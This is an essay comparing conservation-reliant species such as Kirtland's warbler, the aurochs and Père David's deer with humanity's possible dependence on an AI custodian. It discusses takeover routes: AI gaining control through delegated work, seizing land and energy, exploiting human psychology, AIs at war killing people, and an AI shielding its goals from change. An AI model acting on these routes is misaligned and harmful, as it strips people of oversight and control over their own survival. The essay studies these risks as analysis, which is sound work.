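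## Can a custodian be bound to continue?

When nobody can or will end a species' dependence, its future rests on someone's promise to keep managing it. In 2005, Scott and colleagues proposed making that promise a contract, a "recovery management agreement" that the federal wildlife agency would sign before delisting a species. The other party, which they called the conservation manager, would need the legal authority and the money to do the work. It would usually be a federal land agency or a state, tribal or local government, though a charity with a good record could qualify.

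The agreement would have to contain:

- biological goals tied to the species' recovery plan
- the specific actions that its threats call for
- regular evaluation and revision of the methods
- a defined duration
- assurances from the manager that it can carry out the work

Scott and colleagues also wanted the manager to start well before delisting, so that the agency could see whether the work succeeded and whether the manager was dependable.

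The defined duration is a problem for a species whose need has no end date, because a thirty-year agreement lapses unless someone chooses to renew it. The contract can also end early. If the manager stops work, the wildlife agency can take the manager to court. But if the agency has lost interest too, the two can agree to end the contract, and the species has no say because it is not a party.

### What the warbler got

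In *Using Conservation Management Agreements to Secure Postrecovery*, Bocetti, Goble and Scott (2012) applied the idea to Kirtland's warbler. They listed four elements: a partnership able to work on a large enough scale, a plan based on what had already worked, enough money, and legal enforcement.

The warbler got the first two. Audubon reports that the Michigan DNR, the Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service signed an agreement in 2011 to keep working together and published a plan in 2015 setting out each agency's duties. All About Birds' *Kirtland's Warbler Delisted After 47 Years of Conservation Work* reports that the three agencies also had to sign a memorandum of understanding as a condition of delisting, in which they agreed to manage enough habitat to keep the population stable.

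A memorandum of understanding is usually much weaker than a contract. The U.S. Forest Service's *Commitment to Develop a Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Plan* (2010) is an unsigned draft of an early memorandum. According to the draft, the warbler requires "perpetual implementation" of habitat renewal, cowbird control, monitoring, research and education. Yet it would have committed each agency to only 240 hours of one employee's time, to help write a plan. Any party could leave at any time by letter, all spending depended on future appropriations, and nobody could enforce the memorandum in court. The memoranda that the agencies did sign may well have had similar terms, because the draft is on a standard Forest Service form.

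The agencies had committed themselves to creating habitat, but when Breining (2017) wrote *Jack Pine Juggernauts*, nobody had yet offered to pay for trapping cowbirds. Breining quotes a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service biologist who expected the federal money for endangered species to end on delisting. By 2019, a dedicated account under a 2015 agreement with Michigan held more than $2.1 million for cowbird control and other work, and the Service judged that this and the state's commitment were sufficient.

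Whether the account is large enough depends on how much trapping the warbler needs. If it earns 3% a year after inflation, it can pay out $63,000 a year indefinitely, but full trapping cost up to $110,000 a year. Closing the traps saved that expense and gave the account time to grow. If nobody draws on it, it should be able to support full trapping after about 19 years.

#### Can an endowment pay forever?

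An endowment is a fund whose trustees spend only the returns. It is the easiest of these promises to enforce, because trustees must spend the money on the fund's stated purpose, and a state attorney general can usually sue them if they don't.

The Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team estimated that continuing management, monitoring and outreach would cost $376,000 a year. Shortly before the species was delisted, Audubon reported that the team and its allies hoped to raise about $7.5 million to cover this and some short-term research. The yearly cost alone is 5% of that sum, so the fund would have to earn 5% a year after inflation to last forever. If it earned 3%, it would run out in about 31 years, and a permanent fund would need about $12.5 million ($376,000 ÷ 0.03).

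In 2019 the fundraisers had collected only a small fraction of their goal. Two years later, the Natural Resources Foundation of Wisconsin announced in *New fund provides permanent support for rare Wisconsin songbird* that it had taken on a permanent warbler fund for the state, which has less than 1% of the breeding pairs.

Even a full endowment would not cover the most expensive part of the warbler's care, which is replanting jack pines. Timber sales offset that cost, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledged when it delisted the bird that conservation money could not cover it otherwise. An endowment's trustees can guarantee that the warbler's money is spent on the warbler, but they cannot guarantee a market for jack pine or order a forester to cut and plant public land.

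### Does a promise count in court?

Before delisting a species, the Fish and Wildlife Service has to consider whether the laws and rules that will remain are adequate to protect it. *Species Conservation & Recovery Through Adequate Regulatory Mechanisms* (Zellmer, Panarella and Wood, 2020) describes the lawsuits over the Yellowstone grizzly bear, in which judges disagreed about whether a signed strategy was enough.

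Eight federal and state agencies had signed a memorandum agreeing to carry out a conservation strategy for the Yellowstone grizzly bear after its delisting in 2007. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service admitted that it could not compel any of them to do so, and in 2009 a district court overturned the delisting partly for this reason. Two years later, an appeals court found that national forest management plans, national park rules and the Wilderness Act provided enough binding law, because federal agencies managed 98% of the bears' core area. It still kept the bears on the list because whitebark pine, whose seeds they eat, was declining. Judge Sidney Thomas, who dissented in part, thought that the strategy still relied on voluntary measures, which were not binding law.

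The laws that satisfied the appeals court mostly prohibit things like new roads, mines and livestock allotments in wilderness. Such prohibitions suit the grizzly, which mainly needs people to leave it and its habitat alone, but they would do little for the warbler, which needs people to plant pines. Camacho, Kelly and Li (2021), in *Six Priority Recommendations for Improving Conservation Under the ESA*, point out that the Endangered Species Act has the same weakness. The Act tells federal agencies to help conserve listed species, but courts have generally held that this does not oblige them to carry out any particular recovery action. Members of the public can sue under the Act to stop an agency from harming a species, but they have much less chance of forcing it to provide care.

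A binding promise can also lose its force if the method of measuring compliance changes. The Service delisted the Yellowstone bears again in 2017, and a court overturned this too. Officials had been estimating the population with a method that tended to undercount. The states objected to a commitment to adjust the results of any new method to make them comparable with the old ones, so the Service dropped it from the final strategy. The court found that the Service did this to get a deal with the states. Suppose hunting is allowed as long as the count exceeds 500, and the old method counts 500 bears when 700 are alive (these figures are invented). With an accurate new method and no adjustment, hunters could kill 200 bears without anyone breaking the agreement.

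### Watching a species after delisting

The Act requires the Service to monitor a recovered species for at least five years after delisting, and to use its emergency powers promptly if the species is at significant risk. An emergency listing takes effect at once but lasts only 240 days. Ordinary listing takes more than twelve years on average. A population shrinking at the warbler's recent rate (λ of about 0.91) would lose two-thirds of its birds in twelve years.

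The agencies have seldom used this safety net. Zellmer and colleagues cite Daniel Rohlf's finding that the agencies had monitored at most three delisted species, and only ad hoc. In their own rough search of official notices, they found fewer than 20 actions concerning relisting since 1999. The appeals court in the first grizzly case rejected possible relisting as a reason for delisting. But another appeals court, ruling on Great Lakes wolves in 2017, was somewhat reassured by monitoring and emergency powers.

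Five years is also too short for a threat that acts slowly. The warbler's delisting took effect in November 2019, so the legal minimum for monitoring ended in November 2024. The census that revealed the bird's decline came seven months later, when its partners were still counting largely by choice.

Zellmer and colleagues propose a "recovery conservation agreement" that would state who must do what after delisting, how to measure success and how to enforce the terms. The Service would keep supervising the species, which would return to the list automatically or quickly if it missed a threshold. Automatic relisting is better, because an agency that has neglected a species is unlikely to volunteer to take it back. Congress could still repeal the arrangement, as it could repeal the Act.

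### Changes of government

Listing a species does little to secure the staff who care for it. The black-footed ferret is still listed, and people breed it in captivity and try to keep plague out of the prairie dog colonies where it lives. In February 2025 the federal government dismissed thousands of employees who were still on probation, including several hundred at the Fish and Wildlife Service. The coordinator of the ferret's recovery programme was one of them.

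Unions and nonprofit groups sued, and a judge ordered six departments, including the Department of the Interior, which runs the Service, to take their employees back. In April the Supreme Court suspended the order on the ground that the nonprofit groups had not shown standing, meaning a sufficient stake of their own in the outcome. It did not decide whether the dismissals were lawful. Losing a coordinator does not kill ferrets immediately, and other staff and partners can take over some of the work. But prairie dog colonies need repeated treatment against plague, so a programme that stays short of people for several seasons is at much greater risk.

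The rules change with governments too. In 2019, as Camacho and colleagues recount, the agencies ended the automatic ban on harming newly listed threatened species. They restored it in 2024 and proposed ending it again in November 2025. In April 2025 they had also proposed rescinding the regulation under which destroying a listed animal's habitat can count as harming it. These rules mostly govern what other people may do to a species, so their effects on a recovery programme will take longer to show than those of a dismissal. A manager planning a sixty-year cycle of pines has to assume that the rules will change many times.

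### Three herds and their rulers

Long before conservation agencies existed, a few large animals survived because a ruler wanted them. No court could make a king keep protecting them, and in three well-known cases the protection failed.

#### The aurochs

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, survived longest in the forest of Jaktorów, southwest of Warsaw. Only the dukes of Mazovia, and later the kings of Poland, could hunt it. Villagers guarded the herd and put out hay in winter, and in return the crown excused them from other dues.

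Royal inspectors counted 38 aurochs in 1564 and 24 in 1599. This loss of about 1.3% a year would have been easy to miss from one inspection to the next. A few years later four were left, and the last, a cow, died in 1627. The crown had not formally ended its protection, but it enforced the rules less and less, and villagers grazed cattle in the forest. The cattle competed with the aurochs for food and may have infected them with disease. There was no breeding herd elsewhere, so the wild form died out, leaving only its domestic descendants.

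#### The European bison

In Białowieża, a forest now divided between Poland and Belarus, Polish kings reserved the bison for their own hunts. The Russian tsars took over the forest in 1795 and continued to protect the bison, and their gamekeepers fed the herd hay in winter. The herd had about 700 animals when the First World War began.

German troops occupied the forest in 1915 and shot hundreds of bison for meat before their commanders restricted the killing. Soldiers and poachers killed the rest as the occupation collapsed, and the last wild bison in Białowieża died in 1919. The tsars' protection ended because they lost control of the forest, and then their throne, not because they changed their minds about the bison.

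European bison survived because earlier rulers had given animals to zoos and landowners. The war nearly destroyed these captive herds too. At Pszczyna in Silesia, a herd of about 70 fell to three in the disorder that followed the war. Breeders could then find only 54 bison in captivity, and all European bison alive today descend from 12 founders. Bison returned to enclosures in Białowieża in 1929, and keepers released some into the forest in 1952.

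#### Père David's deer

By the nineteenth century the only known herd of Père David's deer lived in a walled imperial hunting park south of Beijing, where guards kept the public out. The French missionary Armand David saw the deer over the wall in 1865, and Europeans obtained live animals for their zoos in the following decades.

In the mid-1890s a flood broke the wall, and hungry people ate many of the deer that escaped. Foreign troops killed most of the remaining animals in 1900, during the Boxer uprising. Around the same time the Duke of Bedford gathered 18 deer from European zoos at Woburn Abbey, his estate in England. Every Père David's deer alive today descends from that herd. For several decades the species again depended on a single custodian, and the herd shrank during the First World War, when food was short. After the Second World War the duke's successors sent deer to other collections,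 and in 1985 some went back to the park near Beijing.

The bison and deer sent abroad were gifts and curiosities, not insurance, but they turned out to matter more than the guards and the hay. A more binding promise might have helped the aurochs, whose custodians became careless. It would not have saved the herds in Białowieża or Beijing, because their custodians could no longer protect them. An enforceable agreement can deal with unwilling custodians, but those that become unable to continue need to be replaced.

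### The mathematics of lapse

Let p be the chance that care lapses in a given year, if it has not lapsed already. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through t years without a lapse is

(1 − p)ᵗ

If the risk of a lapse is 1% a year, the chance of unbroken care for a century is about 37%, which matches the 63% chance of a lapse calculated earlier. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% lowers the chance of a lapse over the century to about 10%. For a 99% chance of unbroken care, the custodian's yearly risk of a lapse must be about one in 10,000.

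No agency can show that its risk is that low, and a short record is poor evidence. Suppose a manager is equally likely to be reliable, with a 0.1% risk of a lapse each year, or unreliable, with a 2% risk. After ten years without a lapse, the chance that the manager is reliable has risen only from 50% to 55%, because most unreliable managers also get through ten years. After a century without a lapse, it is 87%. The trial period that Scott and colleagues wanted before delisting can show whether a manager's methods succeed, but it provides little evidence of whether the manager will still be there in fifty years.

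#### Adding a second custodian

Suppose two custodians each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, either can do all the work alone, and a failed one is always back in place by the next year. Care then lapses only if both fail in the same year. If their failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely, the chance of this is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, each year and about 1% over a century.

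This is a huge improvement on 63%, but it depends on all of those conditions:

| Custodians, each with a 1% yearly risk | Chance that care lapses within a century |
|---|---|
| One | 63% |
| Two, with both needed | 87% |
| Two, either sufficient, a failed one back within a year | 1% |
| The same, but a failed one back only after ten years | 14% |
| The same, but a failed one never replaced | 40% |
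| Two, either sufficient, back within a year, a tenth of each one's risk shared | 10% |

Having more partners makes care less secure if the species needs all of them. The agencies that care for the warbler each manage their own land, so one can only partly replace another. If the Forest Service stopped planting, Michigan could not simply take over the national forests, which contain more than half of the managed habitat.

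Replacing a failed custodian quickly is almost as valuable as having a second one. After the Duke of Bedford's herd became the only one left, Père David's deer had no backup until some went to other collections decades later.

The last row is the hardest to improve. Suppose each custodian has a 1% risk of failing each year, and 0.1 percentage points of that risk come from an event that would disable both at once, such as a war. The two will rarely fail together by coincidence, but the shared event alone has a 10% chance of happening within a century. Adding a third custodian exposed to the same event would barely lower the risk of losing them all. The bison in Białowieża and Pszczyna had different owners in different empires, but one war and its aftermath reached both herds. The Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service likewise have separate staff and land, but both get their money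 from Congress and answer to the same president. To be independent, a second custodian must not be exposed to whatever is most likely to stop the first.

#### Can care last forever?

If the yearly risk of a lapse, p, never falls, a lapse is certain eventually, however small p is. When p is one in a million, the average wait is a million years, but the chance of no lapse in t years, (1 − p)ᵗ, still shrinks towards zero as t grows.

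Care has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Write p₁ for the risk in the first year, p₂ for the second, and so on. The chance that there is never a lapse is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For a small risk p, 1 − p is very close to e⁻ᵖ, so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the risks. The product is above zero if the sum is finite and no single year's risk is 100%, but goes to zero if the sum grows without limit.

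If the risk of a lapse starts at 1% and each year is 2% smaller than the year before, the yearly risks add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of never lapsing is about 61%. The risk could instead be 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. It would still shrink towards zero, but the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit, so a lapse would eventually happen. That would probably take far longer than the present age of the universe, so the certainty of an eventual lapse matters little for practical planning.

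In practice, it matters more whether some part of the risk never shrinks. A custodian can lower p by learning from its mistakes, building up an endowment and training its successors. It has much less control over wars, epidemics and changes of government, and if these add even a small constant risk each year, the sum of the yearly risks is infinite. The same would be true of an AI custodian, even if its goals were more stable than an institution's. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years without a custodian. If a species survives only because of its custodian, the custodian's yearly risk of failure would have to be about one in a million to give the species the same prospects.

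## How could humanity come to depend on an AI's management?

Humanity would be conservation-reliant only if it faced a persistent threat, had a custodian able to hold off that threat, would decline without the custodian's help, and had no practical way to end the dependence. None of these conditions holds today with respect to AI. Using AI every day does not make people conservation-reliant, even if they would find it hard to give up.

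### Testing humanity against the definition

Humans have always faced hunger, cold and disease. Farms could not feed eight billion people without machinery and synthetic fertiliser, so most people already depend on continuous management by other people. Humanity would come to depend on AI only if AI took over that work or a new threat appeared that people could not handle themselves.

AI tools already help with some of the work, but people direct them, just as agencies controlled the cowbird traps that protected the warbler's nests. The agencies were the custodians because they decided each year whether to open the traps. An AI would become a custodian only if it decided for itself whether the care continued and people could not overrule it.

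Humanity has not needed AI to avoid decline. The world's population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8 billion in 2022 with almost no contribution from AI, and it still grows by roughly 0.8% a year (λ = 1.008). If every AI system failed tomorrow, the disruption would be serious, but there is no good reason to think that λ would stay below 1. Humanity would come to depend on AI only if AI did work that keeps people alive and that people could no longer do. At a λ of 0.8, a population of eight billion would fall below 10,000 in 61 years.

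People can still stop relying on AI, because most organisations that use it could go back to the staff and software they had a few years ago. They would lose this option if going back caused greater losses than society could withstand.

Humanity could come to depend on an AI's management in three ways. People could hand over essential work to AI, AI could create dangers that only AI can contain, or an AI could take the resources people live on and then provide for them.

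### Handing over the work

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* that quoted Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with mail bombs. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) noted that some readers had seized on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was technology that copies itself destructively.

Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results would be better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make. The machines would then effectively be in control, and people would depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He also considered a future in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and may choose to look after everyone else. In that case, the custodian would be the elite,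 with AI as its tool.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that competition would leave people little choice but to keep handing control to AI, even if they saw the dependence coming. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one whose AI decides faster, and an army without AI cannot match one that has it. As AI speeds up decisions, others need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take back control, and switching the AI off becomes more disruptive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense disruption.

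But engineers still control the grid, repair it and replace it piece by piece, so being unable to switch a system off does not put that system in charge. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people also lose the ability to change what the machines do or to replace them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work instead, people lose much of their influence over companies and governments at the same time. Companies that profit from AI can then spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. States that live on oil revenue are a partial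 precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. Suppose people receive all income at first, and their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy, increasingly run by and for AI, grows by 10%. After thirty years people have 81% more money, but their share of all income has fallen to about a tenth. If the prices of land and energy have risen as fast as the economy, people can afford only about a tenth as much of either. Food, which needs both, could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

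Poverty of this kind is not yet dependence on a custodian, because nobody is providing care. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers and people can no longer afford to survive, and recommends ensuring that their needs are met. Whoever met those needs would become the custodian. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a state that distributes wealth produced by AI gains economic power over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. If AI also came to make the state's decisions in practice, people's livelihoods would depend on the AI's choices.

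Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who see what is happening and organise against it. He expects major social conflict to redirect or even reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that resistance is difficult because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Jedlička's objection gives good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable, but conflict could also speed it up, for example if governments at odds with their citizens turned to automated policing.

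Handing work over to an AI could put most of humanity in mortal danger without making the species conservation-reliant, because a species is conservation-reliant only if no part of it can sustain itself. If a few million people still farmed without AI, the species could survive the AI's shutdown even if billions of city dwellers could not.

### When can people take the work back?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish reversible delegation from permanent loss of influence. Delegation is reversible as long as people can challenge an AI's decisions, revise its goals and replace it with something that works. Legal authority alone is not enough, because an organisation may have the right to switch an AI off but be unable to do so because it has no alternative. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic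 means of regaining it. A long period without control does not prove that the loss is permanent, since people may still regain control later.

A simple model shows what makes an exit affordable. Suppose AI runs part of the food supply, and a share q of production continues when people switch it off. If production then recovers steadily over R years, the total shortage, measured in years of normal supply, is

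(1 − q) × R ÷ 2

| Production that continues | Shortage if recovery takes 1 year | Shortage if recovery takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 months of food | 3 months of food |
| 50% | 3 months of food | 15 months of food |

A society with four months of stored food could get through three of these four cases if it shared the food evenly. Recovery time matters as much as the share of production lost. The total production lost by ending AI management can therefore grow fivefold without AI taking over any more of the work, because fewer people know how to do it.

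Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to lose skills even under an AI that acts in their interest, because deciding for themselves would give them worse results. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. People can relearn a skill as long as somebody can still teach it, whereas a black robin could not unlearn an inherited habit of laying eggs on the rim of the nest. But people who leave all their decisions to an AI get little practice at making them.

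Skills would probably disappear slowly, like the warbler's habitat after planting stops. If careers last forty years, workers' ages are evenly spread and nobody trains replacements, three-quarters of the skilled workers remain after ten years and half after twenty. A drill in which staff ran the system by hand would go well in the early years but reveal little about the later ones. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent backup systems and tested procedures for switching over. To judge whether these are adequate, a government would need to know both whether the last drill succeeded and how many people are still learning the work.

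### Dangers that only AI can contain

AI could also create the threat that it then holds off, as people did with the plague that threatens the black-footed ferret.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make it easier for terrorists to design pathogens and to attack power and water systems. A pathogen can spread by itself while people are still developing vaccines and treatments. Many infrastructure systems run for years with known software flaws because operators cannot shut them down for repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki add that automated attacks and defences can respond to each other faster than people can deliberate. Defenders might then have to let AI act without their approval, and they could not safely switch it off while the attackers' AI was still running.

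This would produce dependence only if AI could contain the danger and people could not. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in both biology and infrastructure. If that advantage is large enough, AI could not contain the danger either, and humanity would be more like the golden toad, which had no remedy to rely on, than the warbler.

At the present rate of growth, an attack every 25 years would also have to kill more than 18% of humanity each time to bring the average λ below 1. Covid-19 killed well under 1%. The Black Death killed about half of Europe, but even a worldwide plague that deadly every century would leave λ at about 1.001. These calculations assume that growth resumes immediately after each disaster, which may be too optimistic. Growth is also slowing, and if it reaches zero, any repeated loss would shrink the population unless people had more children.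 The average matters less if a single pathogen could kill nearly everyone, which is possible in theory. Against less severe attacks, AI defences could save billions of lives without the species depending on them.

Governments could also try to remove the source of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips, guarding the most capable models against theft and keeping both away from terrorists. If governments could do this but chose an endless contest between AI used for attack and AI used for defence, humanity's dependence would be partly a choice, like the dependence of the salmon behind the Columbia River dams. But once copies of a dangerous model had spread widely, nobody could recall them all, and the need for defence might become permanent.

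Even then, the defending AI would not necessarily be a custodian. If people set its rules and could replace it with another system between attacks, they would still be looking after themselves with a powerful tool.

### Taking what people live on

People caused most of the threats they now manage to protect other species, such as rats on islands and lead in condors' food. An AI could similarly take away what people live on and then provide for them.

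Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials without breaking any law. They compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from a system they cannot understand or influence. A superintelligence might not need to buy these resources. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes a warning that such systems could acquire physical resources so effectively that people would have almost none left.

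This dependence would be more complete than the kind that comes from handing over work. Even communities that had kept their skills and avoided AI would need land, so they could no longer sustain themselves. But the AI's disappearance would be less dangerous. Like wolves in a world without humans, people might recover once they had the land back, provided enough of them still knew how to use it.

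The hardest step to explain is how an AI would take resources. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that intelligence alone does not give a system resources or authority. People grant many of an AI's permissions and can restrict them, and states would defend their territory. An AI would therefore find it much easier to take resources if people had already handed over much of the economy or come to rely on automated defence.

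It also seems odd that an AI would take people's land and then feed them. Humans have done much the same to other species, but usually the people who did the damage were not the ones who later provided the care. Fire crews in Michigan put out fires to protect homes and timber, and biologists later had to find another way to give the warbler young pines. Similarly, if there were many AIs with different goals, some could take resources while others looked after people. It is harder to imagine a single AI doing both, unless it valued people somewhat but valued other uses of the land more. If no AI had a reason to provide for people, they would go extinct rather than become dependent. Taking resources is therefore the most speculative of the three routes, although it has the closest parallels in conservation.

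### What people can do that warblers cannot

Unlike any managed species, people can speak, bargain, organise and keep records, and they also build their possible custodian. Some of these advantages would last better than others if the custodian became much more powerful than people.

Biologists had to work out from blood samples that lead was poisoning condors, whereas people could tell an AI what was harming them and what they wanted, however powerful it became. This would help an AI that cared about them avoid mistakes, but it would not make an indifferent AI care. A much more capable AI might also influence what people asked for, since Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become very good at exploiting human psychological weaknesses.

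People need something to withhold if they are to bargain with AI, and for now AI needs them to build, power and repair it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model how this dependence could favour helpful AI. In their model, AI systems that share software and equipment can fail together, and people help to restore them. If people give priority to systems that have benefited them, helpful systems can spread in the long run, even though helping uses some of those systems' resources. This only works if people identify the helpful systems accurately enough and AI is not too good at recovering without people. If AI cannot restore itself at all, it never drives the human population to zero in the model, because AI also weakens as that population shrinks.

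This bargaining power fades as AI becomes more independent or more numerous. If people can restart 1,000 failed systems a year, they can restart half of 2,000 but only 1% of 100,000. People may also weaken their own position by not checking which systems are helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so each person has reason to leave the work to others. The model explains why dependence on people might not keep AI helpful for long, though it does not show how real AI systems will develop.

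People's power to organise would probably fade for similar reasons. Strikes work because employers need workers, and uprisings sometimes succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated security forces might not refuse, and that AI surveillance could let a state stop a protest before it grew.

Records would last better. Instructions for growing food and generating power could remain useful for centuries if people could read them without an AI's help and had the land and tools to follow them. These instructions could shorten recovery after a shutdown, although people would still need practice. Records would also let people compare the care they received with what an AI or its makers had promised, but people would need some other power to enforce the promise.

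Building the custodian gives people a different kind of advantage, because they use it before the gap in power opens. Only its effects on the AI need to last beyond that point. Lo and Zhao find that helpful behaviour established under human control gradually erodes once the controls end, unless people keep rewarding it. Their result applies to populations of AI systems that vary and compete to spread. A single AI that protected its goals from change would not face the same pressure, so its makers' decisions, including their mistakes, might last much longer. Most people will have no part in those decisions, because only a few companies and governments can make them.

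## Would an AI go on choosing to look after humanity?

If people came to rely on a superintelligence, their survival would depend on how much the AI wanted to keep them alive and how many resources that took. Optimists mostly argue that it would take so few that even an AI that cared only slightly about people would do it.

### The small-cost argument

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems want what people intend, put forward this argument in 2023 in an exchange with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It has four steps:

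1. People care a little about what weaker creatures want. Christiano thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting whatever weak creatures it lived alongside.
2. A superintelligence would gain almost nothing by killing everyone. He guesses somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.
3. An AI might easily end up caring about people slightly.
4. So a concern far weaker than people's concern for animals could be enough to save humanity.

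American spending on species fits the first step. The $1.364 billion that governments spent on listed species in 2012 was about one part in 12,000 of the country's economic output. It still covered only about a third of the need, because saving species is expensive at present. Let k be the share of its resources that a custodian would give up for a species, and c the share that keeping the species costs. The custodian keeps it if

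k > c

If an AI's k were one millionth and c were one billionth, it would have a thousand times as much concern as it needed.

The main drawback Christiano considers is delay. An AI that built up industry as fast as it could would wreck Earth's climate, and he guesses that keeping the planet habitable would slow it down by about a month. The expansion of the universe carries roughly one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of them out of reach. The AI would also have to leave people their sunlight, but Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output. Soares pointed to the resources needed to guard people, who might otherwise build a rival superintelligence. But even several AI guards per person would use a tiny share of such an AI's resources.

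The estimate depends heavily on the AI being patient. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, a month's wait would lose it about 0.08% of everything it hoped to achieve, some 50 million times the estimated loss. Christiano lists impatience among the reasons an AI might kill people. He also accepts that when the stakes are this small for the AI, a slight dislike of people would settle the matter as easily as a slight concern for them.

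He is far from confident that people would survive. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and he thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between AIs. Suppose two AIs are at war and each doubles its industry every month (an invented rate). If one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of its rival's. The pause hardly changes the total the two will eventually own, but it could decide which of them owns it. Keeping the bison in Białowieża also took little sacrifice until a war made them valuable as food.

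A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) repeats an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute. Earth's share of the Sun's light is like a few dollars to a billionaire, yet billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. For a fortune of $200 billion, the equivalent share is about $90. One reply is that a billionaire gets too many such requests to grant them all. That seems right, since giving $90 to each of eight billion people would take over $700 billion. But humanity is a single, conspicuous claimant, and even if an AI gave the same share of sunlight to every one of perhaps eight million species, it would give up only about 0.4% of the total.

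### Keeping people because they are interesting

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the AI model Grok, relies on an AI's curiosity rather than its kindness to protect humanity. In 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people "because we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. UnHerd (2023) reports that he also compared this to how people could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to.

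Musk returned to the comparison in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel pointed out that people also want to understand the universe, yet they are not expanding the chimpanzee's range. Musk answered that people could have wiped out chimpanzees but had set land aside to protect them. He added that an AI would get very few extra robots by eliminating humanity, and would lose the chance to see how humanity developed.

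Chimpanzees are not a reassuring example. The IUCN lists them as endangered, and their numbers are falling because of hunting, forest clearance and disease. Nobody had to decide to exterminate them. Being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since American laboratories experimented on chimpanzees for decades because they are so similar to people.

An AI might also find other things more interesting than people. Musk said that people are at least more interesting than rocks, and Patel replied that they may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that slightly more copies of the same robot would not make up for losing humanity. He is right about identical robots, but the AI could make new kinds, and it could study humanity with far fewer than eight billion people. Musk does not claim certainty. He thinks people will not be able to control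 an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, and can at best try to give it the right values.

### Would an AI acquire the motive?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the comparison with conservation in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mainly argue that an AI would probably never want to preserve nature. They think the human urge to do so looks like an accident of history, and they expect an AI to develop strange desires of its own. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they add that people's habit of caring slightly about almost anything may also be a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past. They give little weight to the good behaviour of current AI systems, because an AI could behave well in training for many reasons that would no longer apply once it had far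 more options.

Christiano had objected to this kind of confidence in 2023. People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they turned out to be at least slightly kind, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them so. AI developers do try to make their models kind, by training them on human writing and rewarding them for treating people well. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that helped to make people kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano thought the length of the list counted against Yudkowsky, because if many separate things can produce a little kindness, other minds will probably have some of their own.

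He conceded that evolution shaped people mostly before they were clever enough to calculate when kindness would benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness is a handicap in that training, enough training will eventually remove it.

A single example is weak evidence about minds that come from a very different process. But nobody knows enough about how training produces goals to be nearly certain that an AI would not care at all. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, though it establishes only real uncertainty about whether an AI would care. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them. His and Yudkowsky's second reply is about that possibility.

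### What a selective custodian would change

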